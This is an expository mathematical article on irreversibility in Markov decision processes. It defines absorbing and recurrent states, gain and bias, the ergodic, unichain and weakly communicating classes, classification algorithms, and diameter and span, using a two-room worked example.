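# Traps, absorbing states and non-ergodicity in sequential decision models: the formal definitions

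## What must a decision model contain before a step can be called irreversible?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts one step at a time in an environment that responds partly by chance. Richard Bellman introduced the model in the 1950s. Since the early 1980s, it has also been the standard model of an unknown environment in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn good behaviour by trial and error (Ortner, 2025, *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*).

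In some MDPs the agent can undo anything it does, while in others a single bad move can permanently cut it off from some states. Mathematicians describe this difference with terms such as ergodic, unichain, communicating, diameter and trap. Textbooks mostly use these terms to exclude awkward cases before proving something about the rest, but the terms also classify the ways an agent can fail to recover what it has lost. They are all defined using a few more basic concepts.

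### The parts of the model

*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) lists five components: a planning horizon (how long the agent goes on acting), a set of states, a set of actions for each state, transition probabilities and rewards. At every step the agent sees the current state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because that probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The theory of irreversible steps mostly assumes finitely many states and actions and an unbounded horizon, since almost anything can be too slow to undo within, say, ten steps.

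Whether a step is irreversible depends on what the model's states record. Puterman and Chan require the state to hold all the relevant information, so that the state and the action together determine the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose a modeller describes a household robot only by the room it stands in. Every move is then reversible, because the robot can walk back. If the modeller also records whether the carpet has a burn in it, some moves become irreversible. If the modeller adds a running count of steps taken, every move becomes irreversible, because the robot never returns to the same state. If the states omit some damage, no later definition of irreversibility can account for it.

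When a process depends on its past, a standard repair is to include the relevant history in the state. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite-State Markov Chains*, the next value depends on the last k values, and the process becomes Markov when the state is defined as the whole string of k values. Returning to an earlier state then requires reproducing all k values, not just the latest one.

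### Two rooms

The smallest useful example has two states, room A and room B. In A the agent can stay, or it can cross to B, which always works. In B it can stay, or it can try to return to A. Each try works with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries, and otherwise the agent is still in B. (Think of a door that sticks.)

The example has two versions with the same moves but different rewards. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it stays in B in Version 1, or in A in Version 2. All other steps give a reward of 0 in both versions.

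### From a policy to a Markov chain

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and can involve randomness. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy involves no randomness. The two-room example has two choices in each room, so it has four deterministic stationary policies.

Once we fix a stationary policy there is nothing left to decide, and what remains is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, write those probabilities as an average over the actions that the policy π might take:

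P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

For instance, under the policy "cross from A, try to return from B", the chain moves from A to B with probability 1. From B, it returns to A with probability p and stays at B with probability 1 − p.

A policy that depends on the history need not produce a Markov chain. If an agent waits ten steps in room B before trying the door, its next move depends on how long it has been there, so the room alone does not determine the probabilities of its next state. Puterman and Chan warn that the "Markov" in "Markov decision process" describes the environment, not necessarily every process an agent can generate in it.

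### Recurrent, transient and absorbing states

Let f(s) be the probability that a finite Markov chain starting in state s ever returns to s. The state is recurrent if f(s) = 1 and transient if f(s) < 1. A chain that starts in a recurrent state returns to it infinitely often, but a chain visits a transient state only finitely often. A recurrent class is a set of recurrent states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves once it enters. Every finite chain has at least one.

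MIT OpenCourseWare uses an equivalent test for finite chains. A state is recurrent if the chain can return to it from every state it can reach from there. The test needs no arithmetic because it depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability, so a transition with a one-in-a-million chance counts the same as a certain one.

For the two rooms the classification runs as follows.

| Policy | If p > 0 | If p = 0 |
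|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | {A} and {B} are separate recurrent classes | {A} and {B} are separate recurrent classes |
| Stay in A, try to return from B | {A} is recurrent, B is transient | {A} and {B} are separate recurrent classes |
| Cross from A, stay in B | {B} is recurrent, A is transient | {B} is recurrent, A is transient |
| Cross from A, try to return from B | {A, B} is a single recurrent class | {B} is recurrent, A is transient |

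Whether a room is recurrent therefore depends on the policy. With p = 0.5, B is transient under one policy and recurrent under the other three, though the door is the same in all four cases. Giving the agent the option of staying put can also change the number of recurrent classes. In a three-state example in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020), every deterministic policy has one recurrent class, but if the modeller lets the agent remain in one more state, some policy has two.

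One can classify states independently of the agent's particular policy by considering only policies that give every action a positive probability. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) relies on the fact that all such policies share the same recurrent classes and the same transient states. In the two-room example, both rooms are recurrent under these policies if p > 0. If p = 0, A is transient and the agent ends up in B.

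Wellner (2013), in *Markov Chain Review*, calls a state j of a Markov chain absorbing if P(j, j) = 1, meaning that the chain stays in j once it gets there. That condition is too weak for an MDP, because both rooms meet it under the policy "stay in A, stay in B", even though the agent could leave A at any time. A state s of an MDP is absorbing if no action leaves it, so that p(s | s, a) = 1 for every action a available in s. Room B is absorbing exactly when p = 0, and room A never is. MIT OpenCourseWare calls a state with no exit a "trapping state". That term is confusing here because absorption depends only on the transitions, while a trap in the sense that matters for catastrophes must also lower the best long-run value the agent can still achieve.

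### Gain and bias

Rewards come in through two quantities. The gain of a policy π from a starting state s is its long-run average reward per step:

g_π(s) = lim (N → ∞) of (1/N) · E_π[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N | start in s]

In a finite model this limit exists for every stationary policy, as Puterman and Chan point out, but it may not exist for policies that depend on the history. The optimal gain g*(s) is the highest gain that any policy achieves from s. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) states that the optimal gain is constant on each recurrent class of a stationary policy but need not be constant over all states. In Version 2 with p = 0, the optimal gain is 1 from A and 0 from B.

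If p is even slightly above zero, the optimal gain from B jumps to 1, because the agent eventually returns to A and its losses on the way vanish in an infinite average. The gain is the same for p = 0.5 and p = 0.000001, so it distinguishes permanent losses from temporary ones but doesn't measure the size of the temporary ones.

Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the gain "underselective" for this reason. They give the example of an agent that must move to an absorbing state paying 1 per step, and can collect either 100 or 1 on the way. Both choices have gain 1, and nobody would be indifferent between them. What tells them apart is the bias, the total head start in reward that a starting state gives beyond the gain:

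h_π(s) = E_π[Σ_t (R_t − g_π(S_t)) | start in s]

If the chain runs in a cycle, the sum does not converge, and we average its partial sums instead. The bias h also solves the equation g + h = r + P_π h, where r lists the expected reward in each state. This equation determines h only up to an additive constant. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (2026) fixes the constant in the usual way, by requiring the long-run average of h to be zero from every starting state.

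Take Version 2 with p > 0 and the sensible policy: stay in A, try to return from B. The gain is 1 from both rooms. In A the agent earns exactly the average, so h(A) = 0. For B the equation reads

1 + h(B) = 0 + p · 0 + (1 − p) · h(B)

and so h(B) = −1/p. An agent in B needs 1/p tries on average and earns 0 instead of 1 on each. With p = 0.01, starting in the wrong room costs 100. In Version 1 the sensible policy is to cross and stay, which gives h(B) = 0 and h(A) = −1, the price of one step spent crossing.

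As p shrinks in Version 2, the bias of B falls to −1,000 and then to −1,000,000, while the gain stays at 1. At p = 0, the gain from B drops to 0. The bias also becomes 0, because an agent that earns nothing forever always earns exactly its average. The loss now appears in the gain instead of the bias, so anyone who looked only at the bias would mistake the worst case for a harmless one.

A difference in bias can take a long time to show up in the total reward. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a chain with two states, with rewards of 0 and 1, that keeps its current state with probability 0.99 at each step. The biases are −25 and +25, but after ten steps the expected totals are only about 0.4 and 9.6, and the full gap of 50 takes hundreds of steps to appear. A difference in bias also doesn't always reflect reward lost on the way to another state. In an example from Ortner, a chain alternates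 forever between rewards of 0 and 1, and its two states have biases of −1/4 and +1/4 only because starting from one of them gives the 1 first.

Many authors discount future rewards instead of averaging them, which makes reversible and irreversible steps harder to tell apart than they are under the gain. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of a reward now, Version 2 is worth 10 to an agent in A. To an agent in B it is worth about 0.83 with p = 0.01 and 0 with p = 0. Discounting therefore gives nearly the same value to B whether a return takes a hundred tries on average or never happens. That is appropriate for some purposes, but it makes discounted value poorly suited to defining irreversibility.

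### Three questions in one word

People who call a step irreversible may be thinking about whether the agent can return to the state it left, how long returning takes, or whether the agent is worse off if it doesn't return.

In the two-room example, the agent can return from B whenever p is greater than zero. The size of p determines how long this takes, with 1/p tries needed on average. If the door opens once in a thousand tries and the agent has 100 steps left, the door will stay shut about nine times in ten, even though return is possible in the model. Whether being unable to return matters depends on the rewards. When p = 0, an agent in B can never go back. It loses nothing in Version 1, where it would not use the door even if it could, but in Version 2 it loses 1 per step forever.

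Absorbing states are often the goal. In the shortest-path problems that Puterman and Chan describe, most rewards are negative and none accrue after the agent reaches an absorbing state, so the agent tries to get there as fast as possible.

### What "can" means

An agent can reach one state from another if some policy gets it there with positive probability. The policy may be different for each pair of states. For example, an agent in a corridor with a room at each end can reach either room, but a deterministic stationary policy always turns the same way and so reaches only one of them. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "inherent reachability" for the condition that every pair of states has such a policy, and describes it as a little tricky because the policy can depend on the pair.

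It also describes a way to make any model satisfy the condition, which is to add actions that lead out of the dead ends at a very large negative reward. If room B in Version 2 with p = 0 is given an exit with a reward of minus a million, the permanent loss becomes a finite one, with gain 1 and a bias of about minus a million. The added exits are useful for computation, and a solution that uses one indicates that something was wrong with the original model. But they also show that whether the agent can return depends largely on the modeller's choices.

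The definition also assumes that whoever picks the policy knows the model, but a real learner usually does not. Ortner notes that a learner that explores will make mistakes, and that some of them leave it in a low-reward part of the state space with no exit. He then considers only models where recovery is possible. Zurek and Chen instead give the learner a simulator that can sample an outcome for any state and action. The learner does not have to visit the state, so it never gets stuck.

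An agent in room A has no simulator, so if it does not know p or the reward in B, it can find out only by crossing. In Version 2 with p = 0, crossing is itself the disaster. Even after crossing, the agent may not know whether it can leave. If p is 0.001, 500 attempts at the door will all fail about 61 per cent of the time, so 500 failures give the agent hardly any evidence about whether it can leave.

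## What do ergodic, unichain, communicating and weakly communicating mean?

Whether a state is recurrent depends on the policy, so classifying a whole MDP requires considering all its policies. A definition can require a property to hold under every policy or only under at least one, and much of the confusion about these terms comes from mixing up the two. The standard classification, in section 8.3 of Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), depends only on the model's transitions, not its rewards.

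### Five classes and six small models

- An MDP is recurrent if every deterministic stationary policy puts all the states in a single recurrent class.
- It is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, perhaps with some transient states besides.
- It is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy, which may differ from pair to pair.
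- It is weakly communicating if it consists of one communicating set that no action leaves and, possibly, other states that are transient under every policy.
- It is multichain if at least one deterministic stationary policy has two or more recurrent classes.

Feinberg and Yang's *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes* defines a multichain model as one that is not unichain. The other classes overlap, and small changes to the two-room example show how.

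Suppose we remove both options to stay put and keep p, the chance that the door from B opens, above zero. An agent in A has to cross, and an agent in B has to keep trying the door, so the agent moves back and forth forever and the MDP is recurrent. It would still be recurrent if the agent could try the door in several ways, such as pushing and pulling, with different nonzero chances of success.

If we then let the agent stay in A, but still not in B, the MDP is unichain because every policy has only one recurrent class. That class is {A} if the policy stays in A and {A, B} if it crosses. The MDP is no longer recurrent, because B is transient under the policy that stays in A.

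The original example with p > 0 is communicating, since the agent can get from either room to the other. It is also multichain, because under the policy "stay in A, stay in B" each room is its own recurrent class. One such policy, even a useless one, is enough to make a model multichain, even if p is 1 and the agent can change rooms at any time.

We can make the model only weakly communicating by adding an entrance hall where every action leads to A. The agent leaves the hall on its first step and no action leads back, but the two rooms still communicate with each other.

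With p = 0 and no hall, the original example is not even weakly communicating. Nothing leads out of B, so B would have to be the communicating set, and A would have to be transient under every policy. But A is not transient under a policy that stays there.

The last model is a machine that must eventually break. It is either working or broken, and nobody can repair it. The only two actions are running it at full speed, which breaks it with probability 0.01 per step, and running it gently, which breaks it with probability 0.001 per step. Every policy has the single recurrent class {broken}, so the model is unichain.

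| Model | Recurrent | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, no staying put, p > 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two rooms, staying only in A, p > 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two rooms, original, p > 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Machine that must break | no | yes | no | yes |
| Entrance hall and two rooms, p > 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| Two rooms, original, p = 0 | no | no | no | no |

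Many papers use "multichain" more loosely than this. Zurek and Chen use "general (multichain)" for all finite MDPs. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, use the word for MDPs that are not weakly communicating, where separate parts of the model can have different optimal gains. The last row of the table is the example to keep in mind when reading such papers. By the strict definition, the third row is multichain too, though nothing in it is irreversible.

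### How the classes nest

Every recurrent MDP is both unichain and communicating, because under every policy its states form a single class and the agent eventually reaches each state from every other. Every communicating MDP is weakly communicating, with no states that are transient under every policy. Every unichain MDP is also weakly communicating, though proving this takes a short argument.

A set of states is closed if no action leads out of it. The set of all states is closed, so we can find a closed set C that has no smaller closed set inside it. The states the agent can reach from any given state in C form a closed set inside C, so they must be all of C. Hence C communicates.

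Now suppose that some policy makes a state outside C recurrent. A process that enters C never leaves it, so that state's recurrent class lies entirely outside C. For the same reason, the policy also has a recurrent class inside C. But in a unichain MDP, every policy has only one recurrent class. All states outside C must therefore be transient under every policy, and the MDP is weakly communicating.

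Feinberg and Yang derive the same result from an older decomposition of MDPs by John Bather. The table shows that no inclusion holds in reverse. Its six rows are all the combinations that the inclusions allow.

### Certain ruin is weakly communicating

The machine that breaks under every policy still belongs to two of the classes that authors use to keep their models well behaved. Suppose it earns 1 per step while it works and 0 afterwards. The gain is then 0 from both states under every policy. The choice of speed affects only the bias of the working state, which is the machine's expected life, 100 steps at full speed and 1,000 if the operator is gentle.

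Suppose the operator also has a third action, switching the machine off for a step, which never damages it. Under the policy "always off", a working machine stays in working order forever, so {working} and {broken} are separate recurrent classes. The model is now multichain and no longer weakly communicating, even though the operator has only gained an option. The new action makes ruin avoidable, and a model with permanent but avoidable ruin is not weakly communicating.

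The same holds for any MDP with an absorbing state x, since we can take C in the argument above to be {x}. Such an MDP is weakly communicating only if all its other states are transient under every policy, in which case the process ends in x with probability 1 whatever the agent does. For these MDPs, unichain is equivalent to weakly communicating. An MDP with an absorbing state cannot be communicating unless it has no other states. Assuming weak communication for a model with an absorbing catastrophe therefore means assuming that the catastrophe will eventually happen whatever the agent does.

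Recurrent MDPs are odd in a different way, because every policy visits every state infinitely often. If one of the states is a burnt-down house, then the house burns down and is rebuilt infinitely often, however careful the agent is. In a communicating MDP, the agent may be able to avoid the fire forever, and if the house does burn down, it can always be rebuilt.

Extra actions can therefore destroy the recurrent and unichain properties but never create them, because those properties concern every policy and there are now more policies. A communicating model stays communicating when actions are added, and a model that isn't communicating may become so. Extra actions can either create or destroy weak communication. The off switch destroyed it for the machine, whereas an exit from room B would create it for the two rooms with p = 0.

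### When the starting state makes no difference in the long run

In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same from every state. Transient states do not affect it, because the agent leaves them after finitely many steps. Inside the communicating set, an agent in a poor state can travel to a good one and then act as if it had started there. The expected reward lost on the way is finite, so it does not change the average over an infinite horizon.

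The converse is false. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, describes an MDP with two parts that never connect. Their optimal average costs may happen to be equal, in which case the starting state makes no difference although the model is not weakly communicating. (He uses costs to be minimised rather than rewards, and calls weak communication "weak accessibility".)

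The two rooms with p = 0 give a counterexample that doesn't depend on a coincidence in the rewards. In Version 1, where staying in B earns 1, an agent in A can cross to B, so the optimal gain is 1 from both rooms. The two gains stay equal if we change the rewards a little.

In Version 2, which has the same transitions but puts the reward in A, the optimal gain is 1 from A and 0 from B. Tsitsiklis proves that whenever an MDP is not weakly communicating, some choice of rewards makes the optimal gain depend on the starting state. Such an MDP has two states i and j, each recurrent under some policy, such that the agent cannot get from i to j. If the reward is high in j and almost zero everywhere else, an agent that starts in j can keep returning to collect it, but an agent that starts in i never gets there. The optimal gains from i and j therefore differ, even after small changes to the rewards.

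The optimal gain is thus constant for every choice of rewards if and only if the model is weakly communicating. Tsitsiklis argues that, for one particular set of rewards, any necessary and sufficient condition for a constant gain would be as hard to check as solving the problem. He concludes that weak communication is the natural condition for a constant gain and that the unichain condition is stronger than necessary.

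Zurek and Chen add that a weakly communicating MDP always has a gain-optimal policy with only one recurrent class. In Version 2 with p > 0, that policy is to stay in A and try the door from B. The model is multichain only because of suboptimal policies. With p = 0, the optimal policy has two recurrent classes, {A} and {B}, and the agent stays in whichever room it starts in.

The unichain condition is still useful. Feinberg and Yang point out that better algorithms exist for unichain MDPs than for general ones. The unichain condition is also the right one for problems with a constraint on long-run behaviour. Tsitsiklis notes that a unichain MDP with such constraints has an optimal policy that is stationary, though perhaps randomised, whereas without the condition, some costs and constraints make every optimal policy depend on time.

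The two rooms with p > 0 show how this happens. Suppose that staying put earns 1 in either room, that every attempt to move earns 0, and that the agent must spend half its time in each room. An agent that starts in A and follows a stationary policy must leave each room at a fixed positive rate, so it always loses some reward to moving. It can make this loss arbitrarily small by moving less often, but if it never moves, it breaks the constraint. An agent that keeps track of time can stay one step in each room, then two, then three, and so on. Its moves become so rare that its average reward reaches 1.

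### "Ergodic" under every policy or under some policy

Authors use "ergodic" for two different classes of MDP, recurrent and communicating. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the definition from Puterman, section 8.3, which requires every deterministic stationary policy to produce a single recurrent class, so "ergodic" here means recurrent. They consider this quite restrictive. They think the optimal policy behaves well as long as the agent can leave any state and reach that policy's recurrent class.

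Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls an MDP ergodic if at least one policy makes the agent visit every state infinitely often with probability 1. It describes this as the least demanding definition and warns that other authors often require ergodicity under every policy. Ryabko and Hutter's *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006) uses the same definition because a learner that does not know its environment will make wrong moves at first, and in an ergodic MDP it can revisit every state after any history of actions.

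Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, require that the agent can reach every state from every other with probability 1 under a suitable policy. They write that in such an environment "every mistake can be recovered from". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, similarly define ergodicity to mean that any state is eventually reachable from any other under a suitable policy.

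In a finite MDP, all these some-policy definitions are equivalent to communicating. Hutter's definition requires one policy that covers all states, while the definition of communicating allows a different policy for each pair of states. But if the MDP is communicating, an agent that chooses at random among all its actions in every state has a positive chance of getting from any state to any other, so all the states form one recurrent class and the agent visits each of them infinitely often. Conversely, if one policy visits every state infinitely often, then for any states i and j, it visits j at some point after visiting i, so j is reachable from i.

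Requiring every state to be reachable from every other with probability 1, rather than just with positive probability, doesn't change which models count as communicating. The two requirements can differ for a single pair of states. Suppose an agent jumping over a pit falls in one time in ten and can't get out. It can reach the far side, but not with certainty. If every state can reach every other, the agent can climb out and jump again until it succeeds. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) includes "with probability 1" in its definition of communicating, which therefore describes the same class.

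The two rooms with p = 0.000001 are therefore ergodic in Hutter's sense but not in Puterman's, because the agent can choose to stay where it is. Of the theorems about ergodic MDPs, only those that use Hutter's definition cover this example. Reading Hutter's definition into a theorem that uses Puterman's overstates what the theorem proves.

In both senses, the agent can never permanently lose access to a state. Moldovan and Abbeel object that the assumption is impractical for most physical systems, which would break before the agent had explored much. Cohen and colleagues compare it with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms designed for bell-curve noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but those designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones, because the ergodic assumption rules out catastrophes.

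"Ergodic" has other uses, sometimes in the same papers. Tsitsiklis calls a recurrent class an "ergodic class". His condition that every policy has a single ergodic class allows transient states, so it is the unichain condition. The machine that must break satisfies this condition, although it is not ergodic in either of the senses above.

Baumann and colleagues also define an ergodic Markov chain as one that can get from every state to every other and is not locked into a cycle. If the two rooms have no options of staying and p is 1, the agent alternates strictly between A and B. By their definitions, this MDP is ergodic even though the only Markov chain it can produce is not.

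"Ergodic" can also describe a policy. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes Moldovan and Abbeel's ergodic policies as those that let the agent recover from any state it visits. Ergodicity of rewards is a separate idea, which compares one long run with the average over many runs.

| Source | What is ergodic | Condition | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
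| Baumann and colleagues, after Puterman | an MDP | every deterministic stationary policy has all states in one recurrent class | recurrent |
| Hutter; Ryabko and Hutter | an MDP | some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1 | communicating |
| Cohen and colleagues | an MDP | a suitable policy leads from any state to any other with probability 1 | communicating |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | an MDP | a suitable policy eventually leads from any state to any other | communicating |
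| Tsitsiklis | a set of states | the process keeps returning to all of them and never leaves | recurrent class |
| Baumann and colleagues | a Markov chain | every state can reach every other, and there is no fixed cycle | irreducible and aperiodic chain |

### How to find the class of a given MDP

A simple graph test shows whether an MDP is communicating. The graph has an arrow from state i to state j whenever some action in i leads to j with positive probability. The MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Two searches from any one state are enough to check this. A forward search shows whether that state can reach all the others, and a backward search shows whether all the others can reach it.

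To check for weak communication, we use the same arrows to find the smallest closed sets, which are the groups of mutually reachable states that no arrow leaves. If there are two or more, the MDP is not weakly communicating. If there is only one, C, we must also check whether the agent could avoid C forever from some state outside it.

Feinberg and Yang give a procedure for questions of this kind. It starts with the set to be avoided and, for every state outside it, deletes each action that leads into the set with positive probability. If a state has no actions left, the procedure adds it to the set. These steps repeat until nothing changes. The states still outside at the end are those from which the agent can avoid the original set forever.

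For the machine, the set to avoid is {broken}. Both speeds lead there with positive probability, so the procedure deletes both, the working state has no actions left, and ruin is unavoidable. If there is an off switch, the procedure keeps that action, and the agent can avoid ruin from the working state. In both models the working state has an arrow to itself and an arrow to the broken state, so only the individual actions show whether the agent can stay in the working state without risking a breakdown.

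The procedure can also test whether an MDP is recurrent if it is run once for each state. If the agent cannot avoid any state forever, wherever it starts, then every recurrent class contains all the states. The work grows in proportion to A·N², where N is the number of states and A is the total number of actions available in them. In 2002, Lodewijk Kallenberg published polynomial-time algorithms for the recurrent, communicating and weakly communicating classes, which means their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model. According to Feinberg and Yang, he left the unichain case open.

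One can always test the unichain property by checking every deterministic stationary policy, but a model with 50 states and two actions in each has about 10¹⁵ of them. There is probably no fast method, because Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy has several recurrent classes is NP-complete. This means that a proposed policy is easy to check, but a fast way of finding one would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

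His proof turns one of those problems, 3SAT, into an MDP. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The MDP has two hubs, a and b, and for each variable a "true" state and a "false" state. At either hub, a random draw can select a variable, and the agent then chooses one of its two truth states. At hub a, the draw may instead select a clause, and the agent must then go to a truth state that would satisfy it. In each truth state the agent chooses which hub to return to.

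If a policy has two recurrent classes, one contains a, the other contains b, and they share no states. For each variable, one truth state is therefore on a's side and the other on b's. The truth states on a's side form an assignment. Every clause that chance can pick from a leads to a state on that side, so the assignment satisfies every clause. Conversely, we can use any assignment that satisfies every clause to build a policy that puts the hubs a and b in separate recurrent classes.

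The unichain test is hard, even though the tests for a stronger condition (recurrent) and a weaker one (weakly communicating) are easy. The two easy tests check whether the agent can avoid a given set of states, which the deletion procedure determines directly. The unichain test checks for several recurrent classes, so it has to find two separate sets of states that can both be closed under the same policy, and any state used in one set is unavailable to the other.

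Knowing which states can lead to which others in one step isn't enough to tell whether an MDP is unichain, as an example by Feinberg and Yang shows. Take two models, each with four states and three actions per state. In the first, each action leads with certainty to a different one of the other three states. One policy moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 and between states 3 and 4, which gives two recurrent classes, so the model is multichain. In the second, each action leads to two of the other three states with probability 0.5 each. Every recurrent class then needs at least three states, so four states can't contain two classes, and the model is unichain. Both models allow a one-step transition from each state to every other, so both are communicating. Knowing that an MDP is communicating therefore doesn't determine whether it is unichain.

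The test is fast in some special cases. If every action has only one possible outcome, a polynomial method can check whether the arrows contain two cycles with no state in common. Feinberg and Yang add models in which some state is recurrent under every policy, as an empty or full buffer often is in a model of a queue, and models with a "stopping" state, where some action stays put with certainty. If there are two stopping states, as in the original two rooms, the MDP is multichain. If there is one, the MDP is unichain exactly when there is no state from which the agent can avoid the stopping state forever. Every absorbing state is a stopping state, so the unichain test is never hard for a model with an absorbing catastrophe.

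Kallenberg's partial test works for some other models. It merges groups of states that the process can move between, whatever the agent does. If all the states merge into one node, the MDP is unichain. If two nodes remain, it is multichain, and if more remain, the test may be inconclusive. Feinberg and Yang show that each of the two methods can classify some models that the other cannot.

All these tests require the modeller to know which transitions have probability exactly zero, which observation alone cannot establish.

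### States that the agent can never visit

The class of an MDP can also depend on states the agent never visits. Fruit and colleagues illustrate this with Mountain Car, a standard control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A state consists of the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. The state space usually includes every combination of the two. But the car cannot have a positive velocity at the left edge, because it would need to gather speed from further left, where there is no track. Just to the right of the edge, it can move right, but only slowly.

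Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, has the same problem. Fruit and colleagues point out that a player who begins with a full wall never sees a wall with a hole in the middle, even though that is a valid picture of the game and the designers could start a game from it.

If the modeller lists such states, the MDP is not communicating, since the agent cannot reach them. Its class then depends on the transitions the modeller assigns to them, even though these transitions don't affect how the car behaves. If the car would roll from an impossible state into the ordinary ones, the impossible states are transient under every policy, and the model is weakly communicating as long as the ordinary states communicate. If the modeller has no data for the impossible states and lets each one lead back to itself, each becomes a separate closed set, and the model is multichain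 and not weakly communicating.

This matters for learning algorithms that assume a communicating model. Fruit and colleagues describe a family of these algorithms that treats every unseen state as easy to reach and highly rewarding. If the list of states includes impossible ones, such an algorithm keeps trying to reach them and never learns to behave well. Removing them by hand can be tedious or even impossible, because the modeller would have to know in advance which states the agent can reach.

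As a remedy, Fruit and colleagues consider only the states that the agent can reach from its starting state, and assume that it can return to the start from each of them. In their view, tasks that restart after each attempt, including Mountain Car, Atari games and balancing a pole on a cart, all satisfy this assumption, because the restart counts as a way back. A fallen pole is recoverable in such a model because the simulation resets it, which is little evidence that a robot could recover from a fall in a workshop.

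A classification based on the states reachable from the starting state can also change as the agent moves. In the two-room example with p = 0, an agent in A can reach both rooms but cannot return from B, so the assumption fails. Once the agent moves to B, it can reach only B, and the assumption holds because a single state trivially communicates with itself.

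## How is the difficulty of getting back measured?

The two-room example is communicating for any p > 0, whether the door opens once in two tries or once in a million. The literature mostly uses two numbers, the diameter and the span, to tell such cases apart. The diameter is the length, in steps, of the hardest journey between two states. The span is the reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best one.

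### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the diameter of an MDP M as

D(M) = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[T(s′ | M, π, s)]

T(s′ | M, π, s) is the number of steps an agent takes to first reach s′ when it starts in s and follows the stationary policy π. For each ordered pair of states, some policy makes the expected number of steps as small as possible. The diameter is the largest of these minimum expected times. The diameter of a finite MDP is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating.

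There are too many policies to try one by one, but this isn't necessary. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats each destination e as a separate problem in which every step costs 1 until the agent arrives. The shortest expected times then satisfy

T(s → e) = min over a of [1 + Σ_{s′ ≠ e} p(s′ | s, a) · T(s′ → e)]

From room B to room A, this becomes T = 1 + (1 − p)·T, so T = 1/p. Going from A to B takes one step. The diameter of the two rooms is therefore 1/p, or 100 if p = 0.01. It is the same in both versions of the example because it depends only on the transitions.

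The diameter is an average, and a single journey can take much longer. With p = 0.01, an agent is still in B after 100 tries about 37 per cent of the time, and after 300 tries about 5 per cent of the time.

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter to bound regret, the reward a learner loses compared with an agent that earns the optimal gain from the first step. A learner that tries a bad action may land in what they call a "bad part" of the MDP and may need up to D steps to get out. For any learning algorithm, and for large enough values of the parameters, they construct an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). With ten states, ten actions and a million steps, this bound is 1,500 for a diameter of 100 and 15,000 for a diameter of 10,000.

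### The span

Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, use a quantity that also depends on the rewards:

sp(h*) = max over s of h*(s) − min over s of h*(s)

where h* is the optimal bias. Its undetermined additive constant cancels in the subtraction.

In Version 1, where staying in B earns 1, the biases are −1 in A and 0 in B, so the span is 1. In Version 2, where staying in A earns 1, they are 0 in A and −1/p in B, so the span is 1/p. For p = 0.01 this gives:

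| | Diameter | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 100 | 100 |

The door is equally hard to open in both versions, but in Version 1 the agent has no reason to open it. The diameter measures how hard it can be to get from one state to another, whether or not the agent would benefit from the move. The span measures how much reward the agent loses by being in a worse state.

The span also limits how far the expected total reward over a finite number of steps can be from the long-run average. For a communicating MDP, Boone (2025) shows in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* that no agent can expect a total reward above T·g* + sp(h*) over T steps, and that an agent that follows a policy with the best gain and bias can expect at least T·g* − sp(h*). In Version 2 with p = 0.01, an agent that starts in B and follows such a policy can therefore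 expect at least 900 over 1,000 steps. The exact figure is only a few thousandths higher.

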